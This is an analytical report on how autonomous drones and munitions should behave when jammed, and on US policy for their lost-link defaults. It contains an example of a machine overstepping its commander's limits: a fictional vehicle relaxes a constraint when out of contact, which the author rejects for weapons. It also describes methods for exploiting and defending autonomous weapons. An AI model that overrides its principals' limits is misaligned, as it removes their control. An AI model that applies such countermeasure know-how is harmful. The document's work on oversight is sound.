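A force can also try to keep its links working by destroying the jammers. In the model, cutting link failures from 70% to 10% raises the average for returning from 3.1 to 7.3, and the average for limited continuation at C = 200 from 4.5 to 7.5. Returning would then average only 0.2 less per sortie than limited continuation, compared with 1.4 less under heavy jamming. A force that wants to keep a conservative default therefore has the most to gain from attacking jammers.

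Powerful jammers are easy to find because they have to transmit. Ukraine had detected about ten Volna Kupol Garant systems by early July 2026, and its 422nd regiment had helped to hit two, one of them within hours of its detection. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's Lasar's Group says its bomber drones destroyed rare Russian Zhitel jammer*, describes a strike that the group says it made 55 kilometres behind the front, on a system that jams satellite navigation as well as satellite and mobile phone links. These attacks may do more than restore the link for a few hours, because they also raise the enemy's cost of jamming. In the model, if that cost exceeds 4.8, jamming is no longer worthwhile for the enemy, even against munitions that return.

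But the enemy can attack jammers too, and can build more of its own. Russia's Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone operators and electronic warfare systems, according to RUSI. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that Russia could make Ukraine's mid-range strikes harder if it produced more jammers. Smaller jammers are also cheap to replace. Monkey prices a medium-range Ukrainian system at about 400,000 hryvnias (roughly $9,000).

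Attacking jammers is a much worse option in a crisis, before a war has started. A government whose patrol drones lose contact near a border would have to strike the other side's territory to destroy the jammers, and that could start the fighting it hoped to avoid. Better radios do not carry this risk, and even a very slow link may be enough for a person to stop an attack. Atherton reports that DARPA, the US military research agency, told developers in its CODE programme to plan for no more than 50 kilobits per second. Scharre estimated that this could carry a low-resolution picture of a military object about every two seconds.

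### Can a force hide its default or vary it?

An enemy who knows a drone's default can do more than stop the attack. Some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret says his unit exploits this by switching a jammer on and off, which holds a drone in one place until it runs out of fuel. Shuty describes jammers that make a fixed-wing drone circle while an interceptor drone comes to destroy it. If every returning munition were lost this way, returning would be worth 0 instead of 1, and the limit for limited continuation would rise from 600 to 800.

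The most famous possible case is Iran's capture of an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, in December 2011. Iran displayed the aircraft on television almost intact. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the link to force the drone onto autopilot, then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran at what it registered as its home base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to its underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two sites.

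There are good reasons to doubt the hijacking claim. Some of the first Iranian reports said that Iran had shot the drone down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone 'downed' by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). A senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and US officials blamed a malfunction. Todd Humphreys, who led a University of Texas navigation laboratory, also found it hard to believe, because the drone probably had access to encrypted military GPS signals. His laboratory later spoofed a civilian drone, as WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* describes, but civilian GPS signals are not encrypted.

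Sources also disagree about the default. David Cenciotti's *Infographic* (The Aviationist, 2011) says that an RQ-170 without a link was supposed to circle until contact returned or its fuel ran out, and would not land by itself. Cenciotti suggests that Iran jammed the link and the drone circled until it crashed. He speculates that a parachute may have softened the impact. His version seems more plausible than a precise landing on a false airfield, but the American explanation of a simple malfunction could also be right. If Cenciotti is right, Iran still benefited from a predictable default, without having to deceive the drone about its position.

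Secrecy would make this kind of exploitation harder, but it would also weaken any deterrent effect, since drones that continue when jammed can deter jamming only if the enemy knows they will continue. The secret is also unlikely to last when an army uses thousands of these weapons. No submarine commander has had to act on a British letter of last resort, but enemy crews see drones lose contact every day and can record what they do next.

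A mixture of defaults might work better. Suppose that a share q of the munitions returns and the rest follow limited continuation, and that the enemy knows q but cannot tell the munitions apart. Jamming then avoids 2.4 + 2.4q in damage per sortie, which exceeds its cost of 3 only if q is above 25%. The attacker could therefore set as many as a quarter of the munitions to return without making jamming worthwhile. These would be most useful on sorties near the neutral border, where mistakes do the most harm, but the enemy also knows where the border is and could jam only there.

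Choosing at random avoids that problem but creates a worse one. If chance decides whether a munition returns or attacks, the commander must be willing to accept an attack on every sortie where the choice is random. If an attack without a link would be too dangerous near the border, making it happen only some of the time doesn't make it acceptable.

Movement settings are much easier to vary. Planners can change the recovery point, the route home and the delay before turning back, so that an enemy cannot wait on the return path or prepare a false landing site. The warhead can still stay locked every time, and planners can tell neighbouring governments about the lock without revealing the route.

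## Can a weapon keep some permissions and lose others?

A weapon that locks its warhead after losing contact can still fly, film and bring back information. Some designs give the weapon separate permissions instead of one overall mode. Each permission depends on certain evidence, such as a recent message or a reliable position, and ends when that evidence disappears. The weapon can then keep doing whatever the remaining evidence supports.

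### Losing the link and then the satellites

While its link works, the munition flying towards the radar near the neutral border is allowed to navigate, film, track objects, send reports and suggest new targets. It may also attack the radar its operator selected.

The link fails ten minutes before the munition reaches the radar. The munition may no longer choose a new target, because under these settings a person has to approve each one. It also mostly stops sending reports, since nobody can receive them and constant transmission would help the enemy find it. Under limited continuation, it may still attack the radar, because its sensors can still confirm the target.

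Four minutes later, jamming also blocks the satellite signals. The munition switches to inertial sensors, and the error in its estimated position starts to grow. It can still recognise the right model of radar, but the neutral neighbour uses that model too. Once the error is large enough that the radar in view might be on the wrong side of the border, permission to attack ends as well.

| Permission | After the link fails | After the satellite position fails too |
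|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Stays | Stays, with a wider margin from the border |
| Observe and record | Stays | Stays |
| Track an object | Stays | Stays, but its map position becomes uncertain |
| Reposition or return | Stays | Stays, using inertial sensors and landmarks |
| Transmit | Only brief attempts to reconnect | Only brief attempts to reconnect |
| Choose a new target | Ends | Ends |
| Attack the selected radar | Stays until the deadline | Ends once the position error is too large |

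Limits on time, area and target type depend on different evidence, so jamming affects them differently. A weapon needs only a clock to enforce a deadline, but it should use its own, because a spoofed satellite signal can carry a false time. To enforce a limit on target type, the weapon has to recognize targets, and decoys can fool its recognition system.

A munition has to know its position to obey a limit on area. Suppose planners allow an attack within 2 kilometres of the radar's last known site, and the munition's position error grows by 100 metres a minute. To be sure of staying inside the boundary, the munition has to reduce the permitted radius by the size of the error. After ten minutes the usable radius is 1 kilometre, and the usable area is a quarter of the original. The munition could still attack the radar at its original site, but not if the radar had moved 1.5 kilometres away.

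### Commander's intent as a list of tasks

The permissions a weapon keeps are more valuable if it has something useful to do with them. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett proposed giving drones a version of commander's intent. This is a short statement of an operation's purpose, key tasks and end state that lets soldiers act when they cannot ask for orders. Corbett thinks the key tasks are the easiest part to translate for a machine, because they are separate and well defined.

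His example is a ground unit that has to find and destroy certain enemy equipment. Its staff rank the equipment by importance and mark the areas where it might be. Operators load the list and the areas into small camera drones before launch. When jamming cuts the link, each drone visits the areas in order and compares its camera images with the list. If GPS has failed too, the drone estimates its position from inertial sensors and a map of its surroundings that it builds as it flies.

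When the drone finds a match, it calculates the target's coordinates from its own estimated position. It flies back to where jamming cut the link and continues towards its operator until it regains contact. It then sends the coordinates, and the operator either repeats the tasks or sets new ones.

The drone never has to fire in this example, even if it carries a weapon, because people decide whether to attack with artillery. But its reports could still cause a mistaken strike. If its estimate of its own position is wrong by 150 metres, the target's coordinates will be wrong by about as much. Each report should therefore include the likely error and the time of the sighting.

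Corbett acknowledged that no single military drone had all the necessary abilities. He knew of little research on turning military orders into tasks for machines, and of none that combined GPS-free navigation with automated target recognition.

The Norwegian Army's new swarm divides the work in a similar way. In *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, published by Norway's defence research establishment (FFI), project member Bjerknes imagines asking the swarm to find every enemy target in a large area, after which the operator decides what to do about them. His example assumes that the findings reach the operator, whereas Corbett's drone can carry them back.

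### More freedom or less when nobody answers?

Tasks written before launch will not always fit what the machine finds. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the machine should then have some room to decide for itself. They object to the usual standard of "meaningful human control", which requires that a person can watch a system and intervene, because jamming may make this impossible. They propose that a commander set the purpose and the limits, and that the machine work out how to achieve the purpose.

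They illustrate this with a fictional story about an unarmed ground vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to stay concealed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message asking for guidance but is in a communications dead zone. It relaxes the limit and takes the detour at once. The commander receives the news partway through and approves.

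Losing contact therefore gives this vehicle more freedom. That seems sensible in the story, because waiting beside the tree could kill the soldier, but the same rule would be dangerous for the munition. If the radar were just outside the permitted area, the software could similarly conclude that the commander would surely approve an attack. An enemy could also trigger the extra freedom by jamming the link. A weapon could safely apply the rule to its route or speed, but not to its use of force.

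In 2020, Bunker judged that commander's intent, mission orders, shared understanding and disciplined initiative were only partly applicable to machines. Hepworth and colleagues also use the story to argue that all four apply, though initiative only within set bounds. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply, since a machine cannot trust a commander. But the vehicle succeeds because the story was written that way, so it is weak evidence that a real vehicle would.

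Devitt's earlier version of the idea suits weapons better. It is based on medical advance directives, in which patients specify their treatment before they lose the ability to decide. A commander would similarly specify in advance which limited actions a weapon may take in which situations.

### Why permissions should return slowly

In August 2026 Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposed in an article for the Modern War Institute that a weapon's permissions should shrink immediately when evidence fails and return only slowly. This is nearly the opposite of the rule in the ambulance story.

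Oktenli is most concerned about what happens when conditions seem to improve. Suppose jamming and smoke have correctly ended the munition's permission to attack, and then one clean position update arrives or the camera holds a steady view of the target for a few seconds. If the software restores the permission as soon as a reading crosses the threshold at which it was lost, one good reading can outweigh half a minute of bad ones. Readings that hover around the threshold would also make the permission switch on and off repeatedly, which he calls "permission flapping".

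Engineers prevent this kind of switching with hysteresis, using different thresholds for turning something off and turning it back on. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so that small changes around 20 degrees have no effect. The munition's software might score the match with the radar from 0 to 100, withdraw permission to attack when the score falls below 80, and restore it only after the score has stayed above 90 for 20 seconds.

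Without hysteresis, an enemy could choose when the munition regained permission to attack by switching a jammer on and off. If the jammer transmitted for eight seconds and paused for two, the munition could regain permission six times a minute. The enemy could time a pause for when a decoy or the neutral country's radar was in view. With the 20-second rule, a two-second pause would never restore permission. Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming can also be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming.

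His recovery rule has four parts:

1. Designers define the evidence that each type of action requires, such as a healthy sensor, a recent position or a confirmed target. Legal and operational reviewers see these conditions before the weapon enters service.
2. A failure of any required evidence removes the permission immediately. Recovery needs good evidence that persists, independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.
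3. A restored permission applies only to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, position estimate or software version changes before the weapon fires, the old permission does not carry over.
4. Testers attack the recovery process itself. They record the permissions throughout a jamming attack and check whether any return too early.

Under US Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits should break off or get further input from an operator. The directive does not set a general test for when a lost permission may return.

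The third part needs more detail before anyone could build it. Oktenli includes the camera frame among the things that must not change, but a video camera produces a new frame many times a second. Designers would have to decide how much the frame can change before the permission lapses. He deliberately leaves the recovery times open too, because they depend on the weapon. A munition near civilians can wait 20 seconds, but a defensive gun cannot if the incoming missile will arrive in 10.

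### Does this give the enemy a sanctuary?

If jamming removes a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy can protect its equipment by jamming constantly. Oktenli raises this objection himself and replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving permissions unchanged would let the weapon attack on poor evidence without defeating the jamming. He would plan a minimum set of useful tasks in advance, so that a weapon that may not attack can still observe, relay data or reposition. The weapon could also keep permission to attack some types of target if several onboard sensors agreed.

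His reply is convincing for jamming that corrupts the weapon's position or its view of the target, but less so for jamming that only cuts the link. The drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine can see a lorry just as well after losing contact, so letting them continue does defeat the jammer. His own rule can allow for this, because a permission ends only when the evidence for it fails. Planners would not require a live link to attack a target that a person has already chosen.

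Jamming can still protect some targets, however. A munition that may only film the radar leaves it intact. The film could help another weapon destroy the radar, but only if someone receives it in time and has a weapon within range. An enemy who understands the rules could therefore put valuable equipment where attackers need fresh confirmation from a person, such as in a town or beside a neutral border, and jam communications there. This is a real military disadvantage, so the rules should require confirmation only where a mistake would be worse than letting the target survive.

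Slow recovery also makes it easier to keep a weapon from attacking. If a weapon needs 20 uninterrupted seconds of good evidence to regain permission to attack, a jammer could prevent that by transmitting for one second in every 20. The jammer would use little power and be hard for the attacking side to find and destroy.

One remedy is to require 20 good seconds out of the last 30, consecutive or not. The enemy would then have to jam for more than a third of the time to keep the permission from returning. The permission would still not return while the jammer transmits for eight seconds and pauses for two, because that pattern leaves only six good seconds in every 30. The disadvantage is that the permission would return sooner after a short fault.

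### Keeping the lock separate from the targeting software

These rules don't help if a fault in the targeting software can also switch them off. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution for civilian search-and-rescue drones. "Fail-operational" means a system keeps doing useful work after a fault instead of only stopping safely.

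Each drone carries a separate hardware monitor that tracks the condition of its navigation, propulsion and communications. The monitor can override the mission-planning software. The drone returns if it loses its link, lands if its satellite positioning is poor, and limits its speed if a motor is damaged. A damaged drone that can still fly may become a radio relay while the others take over its search area.

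Giacomossi and colleagues calculate how good the monitor must be. They assume one flight-computer fault every 10,000 hours and want fewer than one uncontrolled crash every 10 million hours. The monitor's own hardware adds a small risk of 10⁻⁸ an hour. If C is the share of faults the monitor catches, then

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

which gives C > 0.9991. The monitor may miss fewer than nine faults in every 10,000. This is a design target, and nobody has yet tested the design in flight.

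The same arrangement could keep a warhead locked even if the recognition software failed, but designers could not copy the civilian settings unchanged. Landing is a reasonable response to a poor position estimate for a rescue drone over empty countryside, but not for a live munition over enemy-held ground. The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently, multiplying two separate risks of 10⁻⁴ to put the risk of losing both navigation channels at 10⁻⁸ an hour. A jammer could block satellite reception on both channels at once, along with the communications link.

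Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, that many civilian methods work well in cars, factories and energy networks but still need to be tested against an active enemy. They recommend setting a baseline for this testing in 2026–27.

### What trials have shown so far

At least one attack drone on sale has a simple version of these limits. The Raptor, which the Danish company Nordic Wing has sold to Sweden, destroys itself in the air if it cannot acquire its target, loses its radio uplink for a prolonged period, runs low on power or suffers a critical failure, according to Nordic Defence Sector. This description comes from the maker and is not a test result. Self-destruction avoids the recovery problem, because a destroyed drone cannot regain permission to attack. But it also rules out anything else the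 drone could still have done, and an enemy can trigger it by jamming the drone for long enough.

Other makers have tested weapons that fly themselves while a person keeps control of the attack. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* describes a January 2026 test in which one operator assigned targets to three drones and authorised the strikes. The drones then flew to the targets and hit them. The test was meant to show that one person could direct several strikes, so it provides little evidence about jamming.

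Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes a trial with Destinus's Hornet aircraft, which is different from the Hornet that Ukraine uses against Russian convoys. The software followed the terrain and accepted new targets in flight, but the aircraft made its final dive only on command, at a target the operator had designated. A weapon with that setting would not make its final dive if the link failed before the command arrived.

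A Swedish test gave the software much more freedom. Amir (2026) reported it in September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The test took place in January, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of his article. A small drone flew over a test range, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped explosives on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and Amir noted that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

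Scaleout, the Swedish company that supplied the software, reports in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) that the drone scored each detected object and continually updated its ranking, so it could switch to a more valuable target without human approval. If it lost sight of the target, it flew to the last known position and kept searching. It combined many camera frames to locate targets to within 1 or 2 metres, even though heavy fog made detection harder.

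This is good evidence that a small drone can search for and attack a target using only its own computer, but much weaker evidence that limits hold when communications fail. According to InternetUA, the link worked throughout. Scaleout lists GPS drift among the sources of error, which suggests that the drone also had satellite navigation. Scaleout's account does not mention decoys, jamming or the boundary a person drew, so it does not show what the drone would have done if it had detected a target just outside that boundary.

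The software also resumed its attack run as soon as it found the target again with enough confidence. That is close to the single-threshold recovery that Oktenli warns about, although the drone may have had other checks that Scaleout does not describe.

### What remains unproven

Slow recovery protects a weapon from false evidence that lasts a few seconds, but not from steady false evidence. A good dummy radar looks as convincing after 20 minutes as after 20 seconds, and a steady spoofed position could pass the same test. Comparing several kinds of sensor helps because a wooden dummy emits no radar signals, but an enemy can add a transmitter. Scaleout itself expects camouflage and new types of target to make its recognition software less accurate over time.

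Nobody has shown that a weapon can reliably enforce a boundary without satellite navigation. Matching the ground below to stored images works best over distinctive features, so it is harder over snow or open water. The weapon also needs a realistic estimate of its position error. If it calculates an error of 100 metres when the true error is 1 kilometre, it will keep its permission to attack for too long.

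Failures that occur together are the hardest to test. The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires tests of autonomous systems under electronic attack and in degraded states, according to Oktenli, but does not explicitly require testers to record how the permissions change over time. Recording this would take little effort because the weapon's software could log each change.

Covering all the combinations would be far more expensive. Suppose six things can each be working, degraded or failed: the link, the satellite position, the inertial sensors, the camera, the target match and the clock. That makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations, even before considering the order in which they fail. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one combination is below 0.5%, testers need n trials without a single error, where

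0.995ⁿ < 0.05

This gives n = 598, or about 436,000 trials for all the combinations. Testers would have to run most of them in simulation, which can include only the kinds of jamming its designers thought of. They could reserve live flights for the combinations that one jammer can cause, such as losing the link and the satellite position together. That is common near the front in Ukraine, though it might be rare in civilian flying.

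## Who decides what the weapon does when the link is lost?

Limits on when a weapon may attack are of little use if someone can quietly change them. Suppose the US Army buys the munition from the radar example with limited continuation as its default, and an officer later wants to change the default to free search. Whether that happens depends on a policy directive, military lawyers, the office that writes requirements, the manufacturer, a commander and the operator who loads the mission. Few of the people involved see all of the others' decisions.

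### A sentence that disappeared in 2023

American policy used to address this case explicitly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select and attack new targets if communications degraded or failed. The weapons could still attack targets that an authorised person had already selected.

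The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, does not contain that sentence or an equivalent. It mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure.

The department does not seem to have explained the deletion. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and aimed to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, gives only general reasons, such as advances in technology. Human Rights Watch asked why the word "control" had disappeared from several places and was told that this was for technical accuracy, but its review does not mention the sentence on lost communications. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) does not mention it either. Scharre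 led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and annotated the new one paragraph by paragraph, but he commented only on the changes he thought most significant.

One possible reason is that the old sentence only set a condition for skipping a review by senior officials, who could still approve a weapon that did not meet it. The 2023 directive has almost the same effect. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon skip the review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon, and free search after a lost link is such a mode. The officer who wants the munition to search for other radars would need senior approval under either version.

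The deletion matters more when a weapon malfunctions. Under the 2012 rule, designers had to prevent a semi-autonomous weapon from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 test depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a munition that attacks the wrong radar because of a software bug has no autonomous mode to review, and only the general duty to limit failures applies. The 2012 rule was also simple to test, because testers could cut the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything new.

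### What the 2023 directive requires instead

The Department of Defense still requires a weapon that cannot stay within its time and area limits to break off the attack or get further input from an operator. If the link is down, the weapon cannot get that input, so it must break off. Losing the link does not by itself trigger this requirement, so the munition may still attack if it reaches the right radar before its deadline.

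The limit on area was added in 2023. Scharre concludes from it that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, which restricts free search. He also notes that testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, now only have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made this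 an orderly procedure without adding major new limits.

It is hard to know how much the procedure restrains anyone. No weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019, according to Human Rights Watch, and in January 2023 an official declined to say whether any had. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether senior officials have ever rejected a lost-link default.

The 2023 directive also created an exemption from senior review for autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment. Suppose an uncrewed boat has a gun that shoots down approaching drones while someone on shore watches, and an enemy jams the link. Under the directive, the operator should be able to stop such a weapon in time even when the weapon system fails, and jamming is one of the listed causes of failure. On a strict reading, the gun qualifies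 for the exemption only if it ceases fire when it loses contact. On a looser reading, it qualifies if its off switch worked when the boat left port. Under the 2012 rules, senior officials would have had to consider this question before approving the gun.

The directive requires designers to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failure. It defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean "never engaging targets". The duty therefore does not require every weapon to hold its fire after losing contact.

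That is reasonable, because a weapon that never attacks is useless, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. The radar example assumes error rates of 0.5% for limited continuation and 3% for free search, so an official who accepts 1% allows limited continuation but not free search, while one who accepts 5% allows both. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so that office may have more influence over lost-link defaults than its title suggests.

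Human Rights Watch objects that the definition of an unintended engagement now covers force "against" the wrong people or objects, where the old one covered damage to them. The full definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so harm to an ambulance beside the radar would count if it exceeded what the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allowed, even though the munition was aimed at the radar.

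In urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Scharre points out that three officials once had to request the waiver together, whereas now any one of them can. Under the 2012 clause, a waiver could not remove the check that lawyers had reviewed the weapon, and the 2023 clause does not repeat that exception. The armed services still have a separate duty to carry out legal reviews, so these should happen even with a waiver, but there may be no senior official confirming that they are finished. If an enemy suddenly started jamming everything, the need would be urgent, and commanders would be most tempted to use free search.

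### From the lawyer to the launch crew

| Who | What they can change | Who would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Policy officials | Which defaults need senior approval | Anyone, because the directive is public |
| Legal reviewers | Whether a default is lawful for its intended use, and under what conditions | The office buying the weapon |
| Requirements office | Which defaults the weapon offers at all | The armed service, the testers and the manufacturer |
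| Manufacturer | How long a silence counts as a lost link, and how good a target match must be | Its engineers, and testers who look for it |
| Commander | Where, when and against what a unit may use each default | Staff and subordinate units |
| Operator | The target, boundary, deadline and recovery point for one sortie | The crew, and anyone who later reads the mission file |

Lawyers review a weapon before the department buys or modifies it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires such reviews of states that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires them. Reviewers examine the weapon's design and intended uses, but never see most mission files. Approving a weapon to continue its mission within limits against isolated radars after losing its link would not settle whether it could lawfully search freely for targets over a busy road. The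 people who later conduct an attack have a duty to cancel it if circumstances change.

The requirements office decides whether the munition has a free search mode. If it asks for a munition that can attack only a selected target, the officer cannot switch free search on later without new software. If it asks for both modes because free search might be useful one day, the officer may be able to switch it on from a menu.

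A requirement can still leave important decisions to the manufacturer. It might specify only that the munition continues to its selected target after losing contact, so the company's engineers decide whether the link counts as lost after two seconds of silence or after 30. If they lower the score needed for a target match from 90 to 80, the munition will attack more of the right radars and more of the wrong ones, but its default will still be called limited continuation. The Department of Defense requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but these settings may go unchecked unless someone thinks to audit them.

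Commanders can always set stricter limits. For example, the officer's superior could forbid any attack within 20 kilometres of the neutral border when the weapon has no link. Loosening the limits is harder, because the regional commanders who run US operations must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories without approval.

Such rules work only if officers know them. In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of the Army command responsible for future weapons, said he believed current policy required a person to be involved in any decision to use lethal force against another human. There was no such requirement, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Murray erred on the side of caution, but if a four-star general could misread the directive, a captain could easily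 fail to notice that a new lost-link setting turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

An operator can also loosen the default without changing the mode. If the crew types a search radius of 20 kilometres instead of 2, the munition has 100 times the area in which to find something that resembles its target. The directive requires controls that clearly show which actions the system will perform by itself. It does not specifically require the screen to display the lost-link default before launch, although that would be an easy way to catch such errors.

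### Where authority is moving in 2026

Since 2025 the Pentagon has given front-line units more freedom to modify small drones. *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, lets colonels and navy captains buy, test and train with drones of up to about 25 kilograms. It calls for front-line troops to make modifications within 24 hours and for software updates within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and quick approval from the command. It also calls for retraining the drones' models every night on the day's data.

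Those officers may test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal, and only in controlled environments. The memorandum also leaves Directive 3000.09 in force, so a colonel cannot simply approve free search with a live warhead. The greater risk is an update that nobody regards as a change in autonomy. A cybersecurity check can detect malicious code, but it might not reveal that retraining had made the munition more likely to mistake a weather radar for a military one.

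Testing for that takes time. A unit with 24 hours would have to run a trial every 2.4 minutes to complete the 598 error-free trials that would show an error rate below 0.5%. That pace is possible only in simulation. The memorandum encourages units to prefer drones that come with good simulators, though mainly for training.

Control over development, by contrast, is becoming more centralised. In June 2026 Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to his deputy. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, gives the manager power over requirements, autonomy software and safety certification for most drones. The manager can also stop a system from being fielded, as far as the law allows. The under secretary for policy still leads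 on autonomy policy but must coordinate it with the manager. The manager has no authority over how forces use the weapons in operations.

One office could now write a single lost-link requirement for thousands of different drones, which would be much better than having each programme write its own. But the same office has to deliver drones quickly, and the memorandum calls speed of execution "paramount". An official who has promised a delivery date has a reason to certify a weapon before anyone has tested it thoroughly under jamming.

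Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* says the manager does not control some important weapons, including the Navy's medium uncrewed surface vessel and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a jet drone designed to fly with crewed fighters. The Navy set up its own manager in August to coordinate requirements and purchasing for robotic systems, according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026). The two managers are supposed to work together, but similar drones could still end up with different default responses to a lost link.

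In September, Hegseth announced a further change, an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that he wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. The command does not exist yet. An internal memorandum of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for an initial capability, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memorandum.

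The closest precedent is probably Special Operations Command, which trains forces and buys some of its own equipment. Under Directive 3000.09, its commander has the same duties as the heads of the armed services, including arranging legal reviews and submitting autonomous weapons for senior approval. If the new command gets similar powers, one organisation might write the requirement for a drone, buy it, and arrange its legal review. A pilot who discovers a dangerous default would then have a more direct route to the engineer who can fix it, but fewer outsiders would be able to object to the organisation's decisions.

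The directive is due to change. President Trump's order of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the department 90 days to update it, as New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so some of the 2023 rules may already be out of date. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. But the order also directs the military to make autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A weapon on free search could meet that requirement if a commander had approved the search beforehand, so the requirement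 does very little to determine what a weapon should do when its link is lost.

The order also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American troops depend on, according to a summary quoted in the blog Awesome Capital's *Trump signs order accelerating AI in defense* (2026). This would protect a unit from a company that changed overnight what its munitions do when the link is lost. Agencies must also end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The article says this requirement is widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic. A manufacturer that refused to supply free search might therefore lose its government contracts. Arguably,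 voters and their representatives should make this decision instead of a company, but the change removes one of the few parties in the chain that could refuse.

### What other governments publish

Britain's published policy leaves about as much room as the American one. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so a British munition could lose its link and still attack without breaching the policy. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must carry out legal reviews, which a defence ministry centre at Shrivenham conducts. The policy has no specific rule about lost communications and no public list of approving officials comparable to the one in Directive 3000.09.

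Ukraine does not appear to have published any equivalent of the American directive. Its digital ministry's 2024 white paper on regulating AI left defence out. Ukraine has endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States sponsored, and as a party to Additional Protocol I it has the same duty of legal review as Britain. But reviewing the original drone does little to establish how it will behave after a workshop behind the front has rebuilt it.

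Ukrainian units and small manufacturers constantly add guidance modules, swap radios and install new software to keep up with Russian jamming. Many drones run open-source autopilots such as ArduPilot, which lets users choose how the drone responds to a lost radio signal, including by returning, landing or sometimes continuing the stored mission. A technician can change this setting in minutes, and perhaps only the crew will know. To recognise and attack targets, such a drone needs additional software, which companies also sell.

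Units have only some of this freedom. A unit that buys a finished product, such as the PIN-protected VGI-9 module, may be unable to change its targeting software. Outsiders often cannot find out which default a drone has, let alone who chose it, as is the case with the Hornet. Some learn the default only after an accident, as Romania did with the naval drones.

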